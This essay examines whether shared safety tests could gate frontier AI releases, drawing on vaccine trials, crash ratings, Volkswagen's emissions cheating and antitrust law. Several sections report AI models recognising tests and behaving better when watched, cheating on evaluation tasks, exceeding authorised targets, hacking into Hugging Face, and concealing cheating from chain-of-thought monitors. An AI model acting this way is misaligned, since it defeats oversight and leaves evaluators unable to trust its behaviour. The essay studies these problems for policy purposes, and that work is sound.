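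Pausing every developer when one fails the test makes A more willing to report a fault, but it also removes A's reason to avoid one. If B must wait while A repairs its model, the two can release together, and A gets 7 after failing instead of 4. A then gets an average of 7 + p from being careless, as a leader with a long lead does. A pause would deter carelessness better if developers whose models had already passed could keep selling them.

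### The vaccine makers' pledge, September 2020

In the summer of 2020 dozens of companies were racing to produce a Covid-19 vaccine, and President Trump was saying that one could be ready by the election on 3 November. On 30 June the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had published the minimum standard for effectiveness. A vaccine had to cut disease by at least 50% compared with a placebo. *Licensure and Emergency Use Authorization of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19*, a set of slides by an FDA official (Fink, 2020), also lists a requirement that the lower end of the margin of error be above 30%. The same requirements applied whatever technology a company used.

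On 8 September 2020, the heads of nine vaccine makers pledged to seek approval or emergency authorisation only after a large final-stage trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective (Dyer, 2020). The trial had to be designed to meet the requirements of regulators such as the FDA. Pfizer's list of signatories includes direct rivals such as Moderna, AstraZeneca and Pfizer itself.

The FDA then asked vaccine makers to follow trial participants for a median of at least two months after their last dose, because serious side effects usually appear within six weeks. BioPharma Dive noted that this made authorisation before the election nearly impossible. The White House resisted, but the FDA published the rule on 6 October, and Trump called it "just another political hit job", Roll Call (2020) reported. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA head who sat on Pfizer's board, said he knew of nobody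 in the industry who had objected.

The race continued. Pfizer and its partner BioNTech reported strong results on 9 November, applied for authorisation on 20 November after reaching the two-month mark, and received it on 11 December. Moderna received its authorisation a week later. Both vaccines were about 95% effective in their trials.

The German company CureVac suffered financially when its vaccine fell short. The vaccine was 48% effective in the final analysis, just under the American threshold. FDAnews' *CureVac’s COVID-19 Vaccine Falters in Late-Stage Trial* reports that the European Union had agreed to buy 225 million doses, but only if regulators cleared the vaccine. CureVac withdrew it from European review on 11 October 2021. The company's shares fell by as much as 15% the next day, according to *CureVac scraps its first-generation COVID-19 vaccine candidate, shares tumble* (Meyer,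 2021).

The pledge probably required little extra of the nine companies, because the FDA already required such trials. It mattered as a promise not to use a lower standard if politicians offered one. The regulator's approval requirement and the governments' purchase contracts did more to reward a vaccine that worked. Neither could stop a country outside the arrangement from approving a vaccine early. DW reported that Russia registered its own vaccine in August 2020, before final-stage trials.

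A vaccine trial is also unusually hard to pass by luck. With the usual 95% margin of error, a vaccine that was only 30% effective would have cleared the lower bound about one time in 40 (p = 0.025). The risk grows with the number of entrants, as Fink warned. If ten such vaccines had gone through trials, the chance that at least one passed would have been about 22%. Trials can be this reliable because they count cases of the illness that the vaccine is meant to prevent. AI examiners can't measure safety this way, because they would have to wait for catastrophes to happen.

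### Crash tests and the cars they changed

The US New Car Assessment Program (US NCAP) began crashing cars into a wall and publishing the results in 1979. It tested at 35 miles per hour, 5 faster than the tests required by law. A car that did badly could still be sold. The agency in charge replaced its tables of measurements with star ratings in 1993, and since 2007 dealers have had to show the stars on the window sticker.

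The ratings track the risk of death and serious injury in real crashes. In 1994 Charles Kahane, a statistician at the agency, studied head-on collisions between cars of equal weight whose drivers wore seat belts. The driver of a car with a good score was 20% to 25% less likely to die than the driver of one with a poor score. In Sweden, Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall found in 2002 that cars with three or four stars from the European programme, Euro NCAP, had about 30% less risk of fatal and serious injury in collisions than cars with two stars or no rating.

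Seat-belt laws, airbag rules and better engineering came in over the same years as the ratings, so it is hard to tell whether the ratings themselves made cars safer. The best evidence is how manufacturers responded to particular results. Euro NCAP published its first results in February 1997. Carmakers complained that no car could earn four stars, then the maximum, but Volvo's S40 did so that July. The Rover 100 got one star, and Rover stopped making it by the end of the year, although the design was old and might have been dropped soon anyway.

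In January 2014 a related programme tested the Volkswagen Polo sold in India without airbags and gave it no stars. Volkswagen withdrew that version and made airbags standard. The rating seems to have changed what the company chose to sell, since it already sold a safer Polo in Europe and needed no new technology.

Crash ratings work without legal force partly because the people who choose a car also ride in it. A car's air pollution, by contrast, mostly harms other people.

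### Volkswagen builds to the test

American regulators must certify a new car model's exhaust emissions before it can go on sale. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars there with software that recognised the official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017, it admitted that its managers had used the software because they could not meet the American limit with an engine that customers would want.

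In the game's terms, p was close to 1. Every car passed for about six years. Buyers had no reason to complain, since the cars drove well and the extra pollution drifted away.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by measuring three diesel cars on ordinary roads in 2013. The two Volkswagens among them emitted far more than the limit. The company blamed technical faults and recalled the cars, but Californian regulators tested them again and found that the repair had not worked. Volkswagen confessed in September 2015, after regulators refused to certify its 2016 diesels. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and the scandal cost the company more than €30 billion.

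The gate therefore did not work as a test, but it was a powerful threat once somebody had evidence from outside the laboratory. A late penalty can also deter a developer who expects to pass by cheating. At p = 1 a careless laboratory gains 1 by rushing, so if its chance of being caught is one in ten, the fine must exceed 10, which is what the laboratory earns by coming first. Penalties that large are rare, and for a catastrophe they would come too late.

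Volkswagen's rivals also did well on the predictable emissions test, though no one proved that they had cheated. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation found that new European diesels' emissions on the road averaged about seven times the legal limit. The European Union began to phase in road tests in 2017. An AI examiner would likewise need to keep its questions secret, change them regularly and check models already in use, especially because a model can learn to recognise a test even if no engineer intended it to.

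### Who sets the pass mark

Experts disagreed even about the 50% mark for vaccines. Heidt's *FDA to Require 50 Percent Efficacy for COVID-19 Vaccines* reported that some thought it too low and others too demanding. The World Health Organization set the same minimum but preferred 70%, according to BioSpace's *FDA Sets Bar for COVID-19 Vaccine Approval at 50% Effectiveness*. The European regulator set no figure and weighed each vaccine's overall risks and benefits. The FDA later dropped its fixed number.

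A common figure helps competitors coordinate, even if it is somewhat arbitrary, because each knows what its rivals have to achieve. A regulator that judges case by case can make a better decision about a vaccine that is 48% effective, but companies will then lobby over each case, and a careful company can't be sure that its rivals will face the same standard. A fixed threshold is also easier to defend against a president who wants a quick approval.

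Developers know their own models best, but each would like a pass mark that its model meets and a rival's doesn't. FAR.AI partly avoids this problem by basing its proposed minimum on publicly documented attacks that other leading developers already defend against. This is fair because any competent company could meet the standard. But even the best current practice may not be safe enough, which is why FAR.AI calls its standard a floor.

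Outside evaluators have their own incentives. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between AI companies and their evaluators, and possible conflicts of interest. Gray Swan, for example, tests models privately for AI laboratories, though it pays for its public ratings itself. It also developed 12 of its benchmarks with Nvidia, which makes AI models. One of Nvidia's models still came last at resisting hidden instructions, so the collaboration didn't obviously help the company.

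*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that certifiers can be incompetent or captured, citing TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it had promised. Untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe made its money by granting seals. For a shared safety benchmark, it would help to pay examiners whether or not the model passes, and to assign them to developers instead of letting developers choose.

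Someone also has to make the benchmark harder as products improve. By the mid-2000s nearly every new car got four or five stars in the American frontal test, so buyers could no longer learn much from the stars, and the agency introduced a harder system for the 2011 model year. If AI models keep improving at their present speed, a yearly revision would probably be too slow.

### Safety work outside the test

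In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research body, began testing how cars withstand a crash to the front corner on the driver's side. Manufacturers strengthened that corner. In 2016 the institute ran the same kind of test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. Only one did well enough to earn a good rating. The institute soon began rating the passenger's side too.

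Something similar can happen in the two-laboratory game. Suppose that half the harm from a careless release comes from hazards the test doesn't cover, and that ignoring those hazards saves enough time to release first. A laboratory can then do only the work that the test checks, be certain to pass, and earn 9 against a fully careful rival. Both laboratories do this and get 5 each, which is better than the 3 they got without a test but worse than the 7 they could have had.

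A narrow test does some good if developers would otherwise have done nothing. It can do harm if it leads them to move staff from hazards it doesn't cover to ones it does. The leaders of MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, expected measurement to make AI safer. But they warned in IEEE Spectrum's *Announcing a Benchmark for AI Safety* that models can "overfit", doing well on familiar test questions and badly on new ones. They also expected any fixed benchmark to go out of date quickly.

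A model is less likely to pass several tests by chance than one. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on Gray Swan's test of hidden instructions, which fooled it 2.3% of the time. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, exploited loopholes instead of doing the task in 62.8% of trials on a different test. Averaging such scores would let strength in one area hide weakness in another. A gate should therefore require a separate pass on each serious hazard, although every extra test adds a chance of failing a carefully developed model.

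### Models that stay inside the laboratory

A laboratory can use a new model for its own research while it waits for the test result, and can continue if the model fails. If that private use is worth 3, a laboratory whose model fails gets 7 in total, including 4 from late sales. A careless laboratory then once again averages 7 + p, more than a careful one. Private use will be worth more as AI does more of the research, so a test required only for release would deter carelessness less as models became more dangerous.

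A gate can also apply before release. OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that its model Astra had to pass before wider internal deployment, but the company runs that gate itself. In the essay that Altman and Brockman published on 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. If every company accepted this, the gate would apply during development as well as at release. The earlier gate would be harder to enforce because customers and regulators don't see a model that is only used inside the company. Embedded evaluators would have to report whether a developer had used a model before it passed.

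Drug law offers another way to regulate a company's internal practices. FDA's *Development, authorization and licensure of vaccines to prevent COVID-19* (2020) explains that a vaccine gets a licence in the United States only if both the product and the factory that makes it meet the required standards. An AI law could similarly bar a developer from selling any new model until the developer's internal testing, security and use of unreleased models had passed an inspection. A developer that was careless internally would then risk losing sales. This would not deter a laboratory that expected to gain more from keeping its best model to itself than from selling it.

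Even an early gate comes after the model exists, because an examiner needs something to test. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July were being tested on their hacking ability at the time. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI, counts more than 17,000 actions in that attack, which lasted a weekend. Developers would therefore need to show that the testing site was secure before the examiner ran the model.

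## Whether today's AI evaluations could serve as the shared benchmark

In the two-laboratory game, a release gate stopped working once a careless model had a 75% chance of passing. Nobody can estimate that chance for a real AI test, because that would take a large set of models and reliable knowledge of how carefully each was built, which nobody has. An examiner can still check whether a test has the qualities that would keep a careless model's chance of passing low.

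A shared benchmark has to measure danger or the strength of safeguards, since a test of general ability would only rank models by capability. Two examiners testing the same model have to reach the same verdict, or developers will look for the more lenient one. A model should not be able to pass just because it was trained on the test or similar material. The test also has to stay useful for longer than companies and governments take to agree on a pass mark.

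### Safety scores and general ability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues used standard tests of knowledge and reasoning to give each of several dozen language models a single score for general ability. They then checked whether results on safety benchmarks correlated with that score. Many did so closely, including results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A developer could therefore report progress on safety just by building a more capable model. The models they tested are old now, but an examiner could easily repeat the check on any benchmark proposed for a gate.

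If scores on a test of safeguards closely track general ability, the test is flawed, but the same isn't necessarily true of a test of dangerous knowledge. A model with more knowledge of biology usually has more knowledge of dangerous biology too, and the test should reflect that. The gate then needs a separate measure of how well the safeguards keep that knowledge from people who would misuse it.

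Evaluators have to decide whether to switch off a model's safeguards for testing. OpenAI (2026) explained in August that some external hacking tests lower the safeguards to measure the model's underlying capabilities, so the results don't describe how it behaves for customers. They give some idea of what a thief could do with stolen weights. Deciding whether a model can be sold to the public requires results with the safeguards on and off, while deciding whether it can be used internally depends mostly on results with them off.

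Some newer tests measure conduct directly. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI wrote one that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that Astra never did. A gate should test this kind of behaviour, but OpenAI wrote and ran the test and published the result itself. Astra's follow-up, GPT-6.1 Astra, then did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests, so a perfect score for one version is weak evidence about the next.

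### One model, several results

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. Sol cheated on some of the tasks, and the result depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts.

| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
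| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the test can measure |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Each way of counting cheating can be defended. An employer who wanted the work done would call it a failure. But a gate is meant to detect danger, and finding an unexpected way around a barrier is a dangerous skill, as agents showed in July when they went after the scorer's answers.

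The disagreement would matter only for models whose results fall near the limit. If the limit were a time horizon of four hours, Sol would fail however METR counted. If it were 40 hours, the counting rule would decide whether Sol passed, and OpenAI would have a strong reason to dispute the rule.

The harness, the software that connects a model to a test, can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the other preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with the second harness when the testers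 turned its reasoning effort down to none. TNW also admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with a 7.8% for Sol that came from the standard harness.

OpenAI had already run into this problem in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the company was puzzled by Sol's low score, investigated, and found a better set-up. If the test had measured skill at making viruses, a low score would have been good news, and OpenAI would have had much less reason to investigate. A benchmark used as a gate therefore can't leave the choice of set-up to the developer. The examiner would have to search for the strongest set-up, because a determined criminal would, and also test every model with a common set-up so that the models can be compared.

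### Tests that models recognise or outgrow

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published an experiment in training models not to act covertly, for example by secretly sabotaging a task. The training cut covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% across a wide range of tests. But the trained models also recognised more often that they were in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers edited a model's written reasoning to mention a test, and more common when they removed such mentions. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models recognised that they were being tested.

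Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. Examiners would measure a misbehaviour rate of 1%. Making tests more like real work and checking records of real use would help, but examiners need the developer's cooperation for both.

A test can also become too easy. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, thought it difficult to create a durable benchmark. On the standard ARC harness, OpenAI's score rose from 7.8% with Sol, a model METR was testing in June, to 62.7% with Astra in September. METR's suite is also close to its limit, since only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

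When models outgrow a test, it remains more useful as a gate if it measures dangerous capabilities than if it measures safeguards. If every frontier model gets full marks on a test of hacking ability, the examiner can no longer rank them but still knows that they all need strong safeguards. Once every model passes a safeguards test, however, developers no longer have a reason from the test to improve their safeguards.

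### What joint testing has produced

Governments began testing together in November 2024, when the safety institutes of the United States, Britain and Singapore tried out common methods on Meta's Llama 3.1 model. They belonged to the new International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members ran two larger exercises in 2025. One tested the safeguards of two models in ten languages, and the other tested whether AI agents would leak private data, help with fraud or carry out hacking tasks. Much of what the institutes learned was about testing itself. On the hacking tasks, for example, the results changed with the number of attempts and the amount of randomness testers allowed in a model's answers. The exercises were meant to improve methods, and none set a pass mark.

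AILuminate, which MLCommons released in December 2024, came closer to a test that models must pass before deployment. The benchmark gives a chatbot 12,000 secret prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to bad medical advice, and other AI models judge the replies. Another 12,000 prompts are available for practice. The grade compares the chatbot's rate of unacceptable replies with that of a reference made from small open models. A chatbot with less than half the reference's rate is graded "very good". An "excellent" grade requires fewer than one unacceptable reply in a thousand, and no model earned it at the launch.

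AILuminate's secret prompts and fixed grades suit a test that models must pass before deployment, but its first version used single prompts and no sophisticated attacks. A high grade is decent evidence that a chatbot handles ordinary misuse well, but hardly any evidence about how it would handle an expert attacker, or about an agent trying to leave its test environment.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models with some of the outer safeguards off, and published the results in August. In a test of how often models invent facts, OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 refused up to 70% of the questions, while its own o3 and o4-mini refused far fewer but made more mistakes. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 much more willing than Claude or o3 to help with misuse. These comparisons are rough because each company knew its own models and tools better. Setting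 a pass mark for such tests would also require a judgement about whether refusing a question is better than answering it wrongly.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed four companies together, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, for the risk that AI agents inside each company would operate outside the company's control. Except where the report notes otherwise, no company removed anything important to METR's conclusions. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) judged that assessing a whole company at regular intervals was much more promising, at least for misalignment, than assessing one model when it goes on sale. By then the model may have been working inside the company for months.

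A good assessment can also contradict the company. In February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's original review (METR 2026), since updated, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. A shared benchmark would have to attach some consequence to such a verdict, and Anthropic's report attached none.

### Perplexity as a common yardstick

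In November OpenAI suggested a very different kind of measurement. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, appeared on 22 November and proposed that developers compare models by how well they predict text. A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that really did come next, then:

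log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, their product is 1/64, so the log-perplexity is (ln 64)/4, or 1.04, and the perplexity is e^1.04, or 2.83. The model's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice between 2.83 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

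Pachocki published the log-perplexities of OpenAI's models on the company's own code and linked them to what the models could do. The perplexities in the table follow from the formula.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Associated abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | New results in mathematics |
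| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 2 | Unknown, but Pachocki expects them to be transformative |

He wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on what they must achieve before anyone crosses it. Eight days later, in the essay by Altman and Brockman, OpenAI called perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and proposed using it alongside other evaluations to set capability thresholds.

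Perplexity has an advantage over FLOP as a limit. Regulators have to keep lowering a compute cap as algorithms improve, whereas more efficient pretraining shows up directly as lower perplexity. Developers can also forecast perplexity. The GPT-4 technical report (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted the model's final score on the company's internal code from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. A developer could therefore know before a run whether it was likely to cross the limit, and could monitor perplexity during training and stop in time.

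Comparing developers is harder because a model's score depends on the text used to test it. A model usually predicts code better than it predicts a novel, since code is full of repeated names and predictable punctuation. Companies that each tested on their own text would therefore get different figures. A model also has an advantage on any text that resembles its training data. Pachocki notes that performance on code is a poor guide to the abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on.

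The score also depends on the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose a second model gives the four-token text above the same total probability, 1/64, but its tokeniser cuts the text into three tokens. The second model predicted the text equally well, but its log-perplexity is (ln 64)/3, or 1.39, instead of 1.04. Dividing by the text's length in bytes instead of its number of tokens removes the difference. A probability of 1/64 corresponds to 6 bits, so if the text takes up 12 bytes, both models score 0.5 bits per byte.

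Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison between developers' models is possible. It reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, which has the same tokeniser. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a statement by Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, in which he called the access to OpenAI's data a special case and suggested bits per byte and new test sets for wider use. Any shared test text would have to stay secret, so either developers would have to give the examiner their weights, or both sides would need a secure site.

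The biggest gap is training done after pretraining. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's graph, though they came out almost three years apart. Over that time OpenAI taught its models to reason at length, which made them far more capable without improving their text prediction. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of this gain. OpenAI may also have changed tokenisers between those models without correcting for it, which would distort the comparison.

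A developer could also make its model look weaker than it is, as it could with a test that triggers a pause. Lowering the model's confidence in every prediction raises its perplexity but doesn't change how it ranks likely tokens, so the model keeps most of its ability. An examiner with the weights could detect and undo this, but one who relied on the developer's own perplexity figure could not.

Even an honestly reported perplexity figure doesn't measure danger. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which perplexity. Mowshowitz accepts that perplexity and ability are correlated but doubts how much one causes the other, since everything about the models was improving at the same time. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date. Anthropic prefers tests of particular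 capabilities. It had not published its own perplexity figures when Mowshowitz wrote, although he thought securities law might prevent it from doing so until mid-December.

### Monitorability as the condition for going on

OpenAI thinks developers should have to show that they can monitor a model before they go beyond the first threshold. The main way to monitor a model today is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes three ways to test how much that reasoning reveals. In the first, researchers change a detail of the task, such as adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the model. In the second, they check whether the reasoning contains the steps that the task required. In the third, a monitor tries to tell whether the result has some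 property, such as a hidden flaw.

Guan and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it catches by the share of harmless cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, and one that flags every case scores zero. They found that most frontier models can be monitored fairly well, but not perfectly.

A condition like this is closer to what a gate should measure than perplexity is, but developers could train models to satisfy it. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its reasoning mentioned cheating. The model went on cheating but stopped writing about it. A company that needed a good monitorability score could do the same thing, perhaps by accident, and end up with a model whose reasoning looked clean but revealed less. To rule this out, an examiner has to know how the company trained the model, which a test of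 the finished model can't establish.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could find out whether today's AI evaluations would work as the shared benchmark. The employee-like access that Amodei and Altman promised them in September was a large change from earlier practice. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text before publication. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking significant control over publication this October.

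Anthropic then became more open, announcing on 15 October that six METR researchers had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk teams. They still can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Withholding the architecture could matter for monitoring, because a different architecture might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

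METR is the only evaluator with this much access, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). SecureBio, a biosecurity group on the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic also named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody with significant commercial ties to a laboratory should do this job. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though the companies let it use their models for free.

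METR had unusually good access for its earlier review of Anthropic's research speed, which was separate from the embedded programme, but it couldn't establish whether Anthropic had reached a threshold in its own policy. That policy calls for much stronger safeguards once AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR spent about 11 weeks with internal data and staff. Its best guess was that progress had doubled in speed, which is almost exactly the threshold, but its range ran from 1.3 to 3 times.

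Anthropic also removed most of METR's reasoning about how much of the speed-up came from AI. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a fair reason to withhold them from the public, but a weaker one to withhold them from a second evaluator bound by the same duty of secrecy. A gate would need a second evaluator so that the verdict did not depend on one organisation's judgement.

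OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four assessors:

| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months, and OpenAI approves which staff it can interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Only that run in the first phase |
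| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publishing of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and correct their training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomed the assessors and the questions they would study, but concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. The projects are short, the assessors cannot read the company's internal messages, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which was the main purpose of an embedded evaluator. He also quotes three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, who think the terms make it easy to hide things. The researchers have a grievance against OpenAI, but they also worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation and know how the company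 handles outsiders.

OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. The limits on publishing are less strict for Apollo than they sound, since OpenAI cannot censor it merely because a finding is unfavourable. Even so, Mowshowitz seems right about the promise, because an employee who needed the employer's approval for each conversation would have little of the access employees normally have.

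Giving evaluators more access would also give them more to read. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. An evaluator who has to deliver a verdict before each release would depend on such agents even more.

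### Which uses present tests can bear

Today's tests are good enough for published ratings if each score comes with its test set-up and margin of error. Buyers can also make passing them a condition of purchase. A bank, for example, can test how well a model resists hidden instructions on the system it intends to run, using attacks the developer has never seen. The bank only has to decide whether the model is fit for that one job.

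Failed evaluations are a far more reliable basis for a legal gate than passed ones. If a model helps an examiner plan an attack, it has the capability and its safeguards didn't stop it. A refusal is weaker evidence, because the examiner may have used a poor set-up or the model may have recognised the test. So a law could reasonably block any model whose safeguards fail against well-known attacks, as FAR.AI's proposed minimum would. It could not treat the models that pass as safe, and a careless developer would still have a fair chance of passing on hazards that nobody tests well.

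The same asymmetry makes present tests usable as a trigger for a pause, especially a short one. Perplexity could serve as an early warning. If crossing an agreed threshold led only to a few weeks of closer examination, a badly chosen threshold would waste some time but would not ban a harmless model. Developers could start by tracking changes in their own perplexity scores, which doesn't require a common text or tokeniser.

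Ending a pause is the hardest use of evaluations, because it requires evidence that something won't happen. To be 95% confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than one task in a thousand, an examiner needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. For one in a million, the examiner needs about three million trials, and the model must not recognise any of them as a test. At that rate, a company whose agents carried out three million tasks a week could still average up to three failures a week.

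## What could bind the companies: antitrust law, contracts and statute

If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed not to sell any model that failed a common test, the agreement might be illegal in the United States, however good the test was. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an antitrust law of 1890, bans agreements "in restraint of trade", and competitors who agree to slow down restrain trade almost by definition. A company that breaks the law can owe its customers three times the damage it caused. In serious cases the Justice Department can prosecute, and a court can fine a company $100 million and imprison its managers for up to ten years.

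Some customers have already sued. Nine days after Amodei's September essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a claim that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers. Section 1 applies only if the companies made an agreement, and executives' public statements that the pace should slow are weak evidence of one.

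A company may also slow down on its own, or because it sees a rival doing so. The pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model could therefore be lawful, since each firm only watches the other and responds. The antitrust risk begins when companies exchange assurances before slowing down, because a judge can infer an agreement even if nobody signed anything.

### Why safety is a weak defence

Holland & Knight, a law firm that analysed pacing agreements this autumn, describes two ways a court could judge one. Some agreements between competitors, including those to fix prices, share out customers or limit output, are "per se" illegal, meaning they are illegal regardless of any benefits. Courts judge other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The firm thinks this classification would decide the case, because an agreement whose only purpose was to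 restrict production would probably be illegal even if it had a safety justification.

Even the second route leaves little room for safety arguments. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a code of ethics that barred engineers from discussing fees until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap, careless designs and endanger the public. Amodei's case for pacing has the same structure. The Court refused to weigh the society's argument, because the policy of the Sherman Act "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad." Defendants can justify a restraint by showing that it helps competition, but not by showing that competition is dangerous.

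Regulators have also taken action against companies for agreeing on how fast to develop a technology. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for a similar agreement on cleaning diesel exhaust. The carmakers held back a technology that protected the public, whereas AI companies would be holding back a risky one, but after the 1978 ruling it's hard to use that difference as a defence.

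### From a common test to an agreed limit

A shared test is easier to defend because it helps competition directly, by letting careful companies win customers. The table ranks possible agreements by legal risk. The ranking is an inference from the general rules, since no court has ruled on an agreement to pace AI development.

| Agreement among rivals | Likely treatment | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
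| Research safety together, on separate timetables | Balancing | Low |
| Use a common test and publish the scores | Balancing | Low, unless someone rigs the test |
| Sell no model that fails the test | Balancing at best | Substantial |
| Cap the compute each company may use | Probably automatic illegality | High |
| Train or release nothing before an agreed date | Automatic illegality | Highest |

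Companies could rig a shared standard against their competitors. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, packed a standards body's meeting with new members who voted against plastic conduit. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law applied to the manufacturers' conduct. A laboratory that shaped a benchmark around a rival's weakness would also risk antitrust liability.

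A compute cap would be slightly easier to defend under antitrust law than a shared release date, because companies could still compete over what they build within the cap, though both limit what customers can buy.

### Ways round the problem

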